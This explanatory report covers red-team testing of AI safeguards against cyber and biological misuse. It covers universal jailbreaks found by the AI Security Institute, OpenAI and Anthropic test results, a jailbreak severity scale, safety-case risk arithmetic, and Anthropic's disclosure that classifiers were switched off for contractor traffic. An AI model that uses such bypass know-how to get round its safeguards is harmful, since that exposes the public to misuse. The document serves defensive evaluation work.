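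The choice of attacks can mislead professional evaluators too. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study on how this choice alone can undermine claims that a monitoring system is reliable.

### Jailbreaks in every system tested

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

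The same report describes an encouraging 40-fold increase in the effort needed to break a model, based on two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to break the later one using a new and complex attack. The first attack worked on 98% of requests and the second on 89%. But the figure comes from a single pair of models, and all the requests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics, so it is not evidence about cybercrime.

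Protection varied greatly between companies and topics as well. The table shows how long experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak in four comparisons.

| What differed | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (biology) | Earlier model: 10 minutes | Model released six months later: over 7 hours |
| Developer (biology) | One company's model: 30 minutes | Another company's model: about ten times as long |
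| Topic (same model) | A topic other than biology: 10 minutes | Biology: 5 hours |
| Access to the model's parameters | Open-weight model: 20 minutes | Well-defended closed model: 5 hours |

Experts got past the same model's safeguards 30 times faster on another topic than on biology. The Institute does not name the other topic, but this comparison is the most relevant one for cybersecurity. The Institute offers two explanations. Some developers build extra classifiers for only one topic, and a topic with few innocent uses is easier to block without obstructing honest users. The second explanation implies that cybersecurity is harder to block, because it has many innocent uses.

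Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fit this explanation. In deliberately difficult tests, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. It missed nearly four times as large a share of the cybersecurity cases, though these may have been harder.

More capable models are not necessarily better protected. The AI Security Institute compared models' resistance to attacks from a public competition with their scores on a difficult science test. Those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into developing and testing them. A good result for one company's model is therefore little evidence of how well another's is protected, so customers and regulators have reason to ask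 about each product separately.

### Cybersecurity safeguards in 2026

The Institute's 2026 work with OpenAI dealt with cybercrime directly. OpenAI reports that the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request the company had given them, including ones in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the Institute had a configuration problem, so the testers could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testers, but it gives no such result for the Institute's jailbreak.

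For GPT-5.6, which followed in July, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Four private firms also tested the safeguards for over a month. The best jailbreak from the automated search hardly reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made further changes.

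The length of these tasks may explain part of the low initial rate. An agent can need hundreds of interactions with its tools to finish one, and the attacker has to get all of them past the safeguards. If a classifier had a 1% chance of catching each of 200 steps, independently, about 13% of attacks would finish.

Even so, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working while an agent performed long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the Institute reported, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The fall from 10% to 0% is therefore good evidence that OpenAI blocked one attack, but not a reliable measure of how its safeguards would handle attacks it had not yet seen.

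As in their work with Anthropic, the Institute's testers had help that criminals lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. But a criminal group can search for weeks, and only one group has to succeed if it shares or sells the result. It would also be unwise to compare these times with the 10 minutes in the 2025 report and conclude that cyber safeguards have become many times stronger, because the tests differed in access, models and requests.

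Automation could make such searches take less work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

How hard a safeguard is to break depends on how much help an attacker needs from the model. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic judged that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is a fair description of finding a universal jailbreak, since no tester had found one, but it fits less well with the single-question jailbreaks that the Institute found in hours.

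Anthropic's own searches for jailbreaks also seem to find less than the Institute's. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, inferred this from the company's discussion of its biology classifiers, and doubted that even the Institute was near the limit of what attackers could achieve. Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.

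The overlap between two teams' findings can indicate how many jailbreaks both have missed. Suppose one team finds 10 jailbreaks and another, working separately, finds 8, of which 2 are the same. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's jailbreaks. If it has also found a fifth of all jailbreaks, there are about 40 (8 ÷ 0.2), of which the two teams together have found 16. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easier jailbreaks. People may also disagree about whether two jailbreaks are the same. But a system card that included the overlap would be more informative than one that gave only the hours spent testing.

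### How serious a jailbreak is

If every system has jailbreaks, judging how much damage each jailbreak could do is more useful than counting them. Anthropic is developing a draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with its Glasswing partners so that companies and governments can describe the risk in the same terms. The levels run from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

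The table shows what can lower a jailbreak's score on each of the four axes.

| Axis | What assessors judge | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | An expert has to pick out the few answers that work |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The user needs advanced skill with language models |
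| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in handling language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a jailbreak might produce work that impresses an expert hacker but require a jailbreak specialist to operate.

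Assessors might assign a higher level than the scores give if a single output is dangerous by itself, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer cannot fix the weakness quickly. They might also do so if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another that the developer has not yet fixed.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is always rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. This is why the rating in the Log4Shell example falls to CJS-0 once ordinary scanners can find the flaw.

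The baseline of existing tools can move quickly. In late 2025, the AI Security Institute, citing external data, estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A jailbreak that deserved a high rating in January could deserve zero by the autumn, even if nobody had fixed it. The baseline also includes comparable models that are already public, so if a developer releases a capable model with loose safeguards, later jailbreaks of its stronger models will look less serious.

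### Who grades the failures

Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same work that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, which would give their technique a rating of CJS-0. Some US officials said the technique unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, which would mean high scores for both capability gain and breadth. The scale cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the technique could do, not about how to rate it.

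Anthropic was in a strong position to win such an argument because it chose the tasks for the comparison with other models, ran it and published the result. Within weeks it also published a scale whose most decisive rule matched the defence it had used. The rule is reasonable, but a developer has a commercial interest in finding that a jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

Pliny the Liberator's claim to have jailbroken Fable that same month was even harder for outsiders to judge. Screenshots can show that a model produced alarming text, but not whether the text was correct or whether an ordinary search would have turned up the same information. Anthropic's test was whether the model had given meaningful assistance, and an expert would need the full answers to judge that. Proving Anthropic wrong in public might have required publishing dangerous material.

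Independent assessors could score disputed jailbreaks in private and publish only the ratings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can already demand an external audit of the risk reports Anthropic issues every few months. The Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

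Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, check the draft against internal documents and messages. It published the model's criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Few companies would publish such criticism of their own report, but the review was not independent, because Anthropic trained the model.

### Turning test results into a risk estimate

A severity rating applies to one jailbreak, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of the total harm people might do with it. The developer can justify such an estimate with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute introduced an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

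The central step is to convert the effort that red teams needed into a number of successful attacks. A simple version of the calculation is:

extra attacks per year = people who get past the safeguards × chance that the model's help makes the difference

The expected harm is the result multiplied by the average damage per attack. An example shows how testing effort, attackers' costs and response time affect the calculation. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a serious attack. Red teams needed about 40 hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer judges that 2% of the 1,000, or 20 people, have the skill and patience to do the same.

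The others depend on someone posting a jailbreak in public. If this happens four times a year and the developer blocks each one within two days, the model is exposed for eight days a year. About 22 of the 1,000 would happen to want help on those days (1,000 × 8 ÷ 365). If each repair takes two weeks, the model is exposed for 56 days, and about 153 would.

Now suppose one in ten people who get the model's help carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't have. Ignoring any overlap between the groups, the model would lead to about 4 extra attacks a year with quick repairs and about 17 with slow ones, so quick repairs would prevent about 13. Reducing the share of attackers who can find a jailbreak from 2% to 1% would prevent only one attack. These results would change if attackers rarely shared their methods.

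The result holds only if red teams are at least as good as the attackers, and the Institute's record gives developers some reason to doubt that their own staff are. It also depends on attackers giving up when the work becomes expensive. Seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $1,400, which would deter a bored teenager but not a gang that expects a large ransom. The result would also not hold if attackers who found the model well defended waited for the next public jailbreak.

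Response time starts only when the developer learns of a jailbreak, so a group that keeps its method secret could use it for months. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but Fable was switched off for most of that time. A company that kept its model running while it worked on a similar fix would leave the model exposed until the fix was in place.

Average damage per attack is probably the least reliable input to a risk estimate for cybercrime. Most attacks do limited harm, but one that spreads by itself or shuts down a power grid could do more than all the others combined. Red teaming cannot show how often such attacks might happen.

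Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimates the danger from biological and chemical weapons but not from hacking. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive cyber is not among the four threats in the company's formal safety policy, so it has no chapter, rating or threshold. thezvi thought the omission odd but accepted that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to meet the policy's standard. Anthropic has published much evidence about its cyber safeguards elsewhere, but without an overall estimate, readers cannot tell how much risk the company thinks remains.

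### Safeguards that were not running

A safety case also assumes that attackers will face the same safeguards that the red teams tested. The August report disclosed that this assumption had been false for part of Anthropic's traffic for eleven months. The failure involved classifiers for biology, not cybersecurity, but the same kind of mistake could disable any classifier.

Anthropic uses outside firms whose workers talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The firms vetted these workers themselves, many with checks too weak to keep out a would-be attacker.

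The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. A red team could have attacked the public product for years without discovering this, because the fault was in a different route to the same models.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

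Finding nothing concerning in the sample of 30 doesn't rule out misuse. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, about 35 of the 378 conversations could still be concerning. Misuse would also be hardest to spot in this group, because red teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed.

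The company also corrected its previous risk report. In February it had rated the risk as "very low" without considering these feedback platforms, and it now thinks the rating should have been "low". It said finding the gap made it more likely that it had missed similar problems.

Anthropic had already found another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview running without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this route to the models had been open for several weeks.

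thezvi suggests that when people claim to have got around a company's classifiers, there is a good chance that they literally went around them and never needed a jailbreak. Developers can look for such gaps much more cheaply than for jailbreaks. They can regularly send a request that the classifiers ought to block through every route into the model, including the ones that only staff and contractors use, and check that the classifiers both block it and record it.
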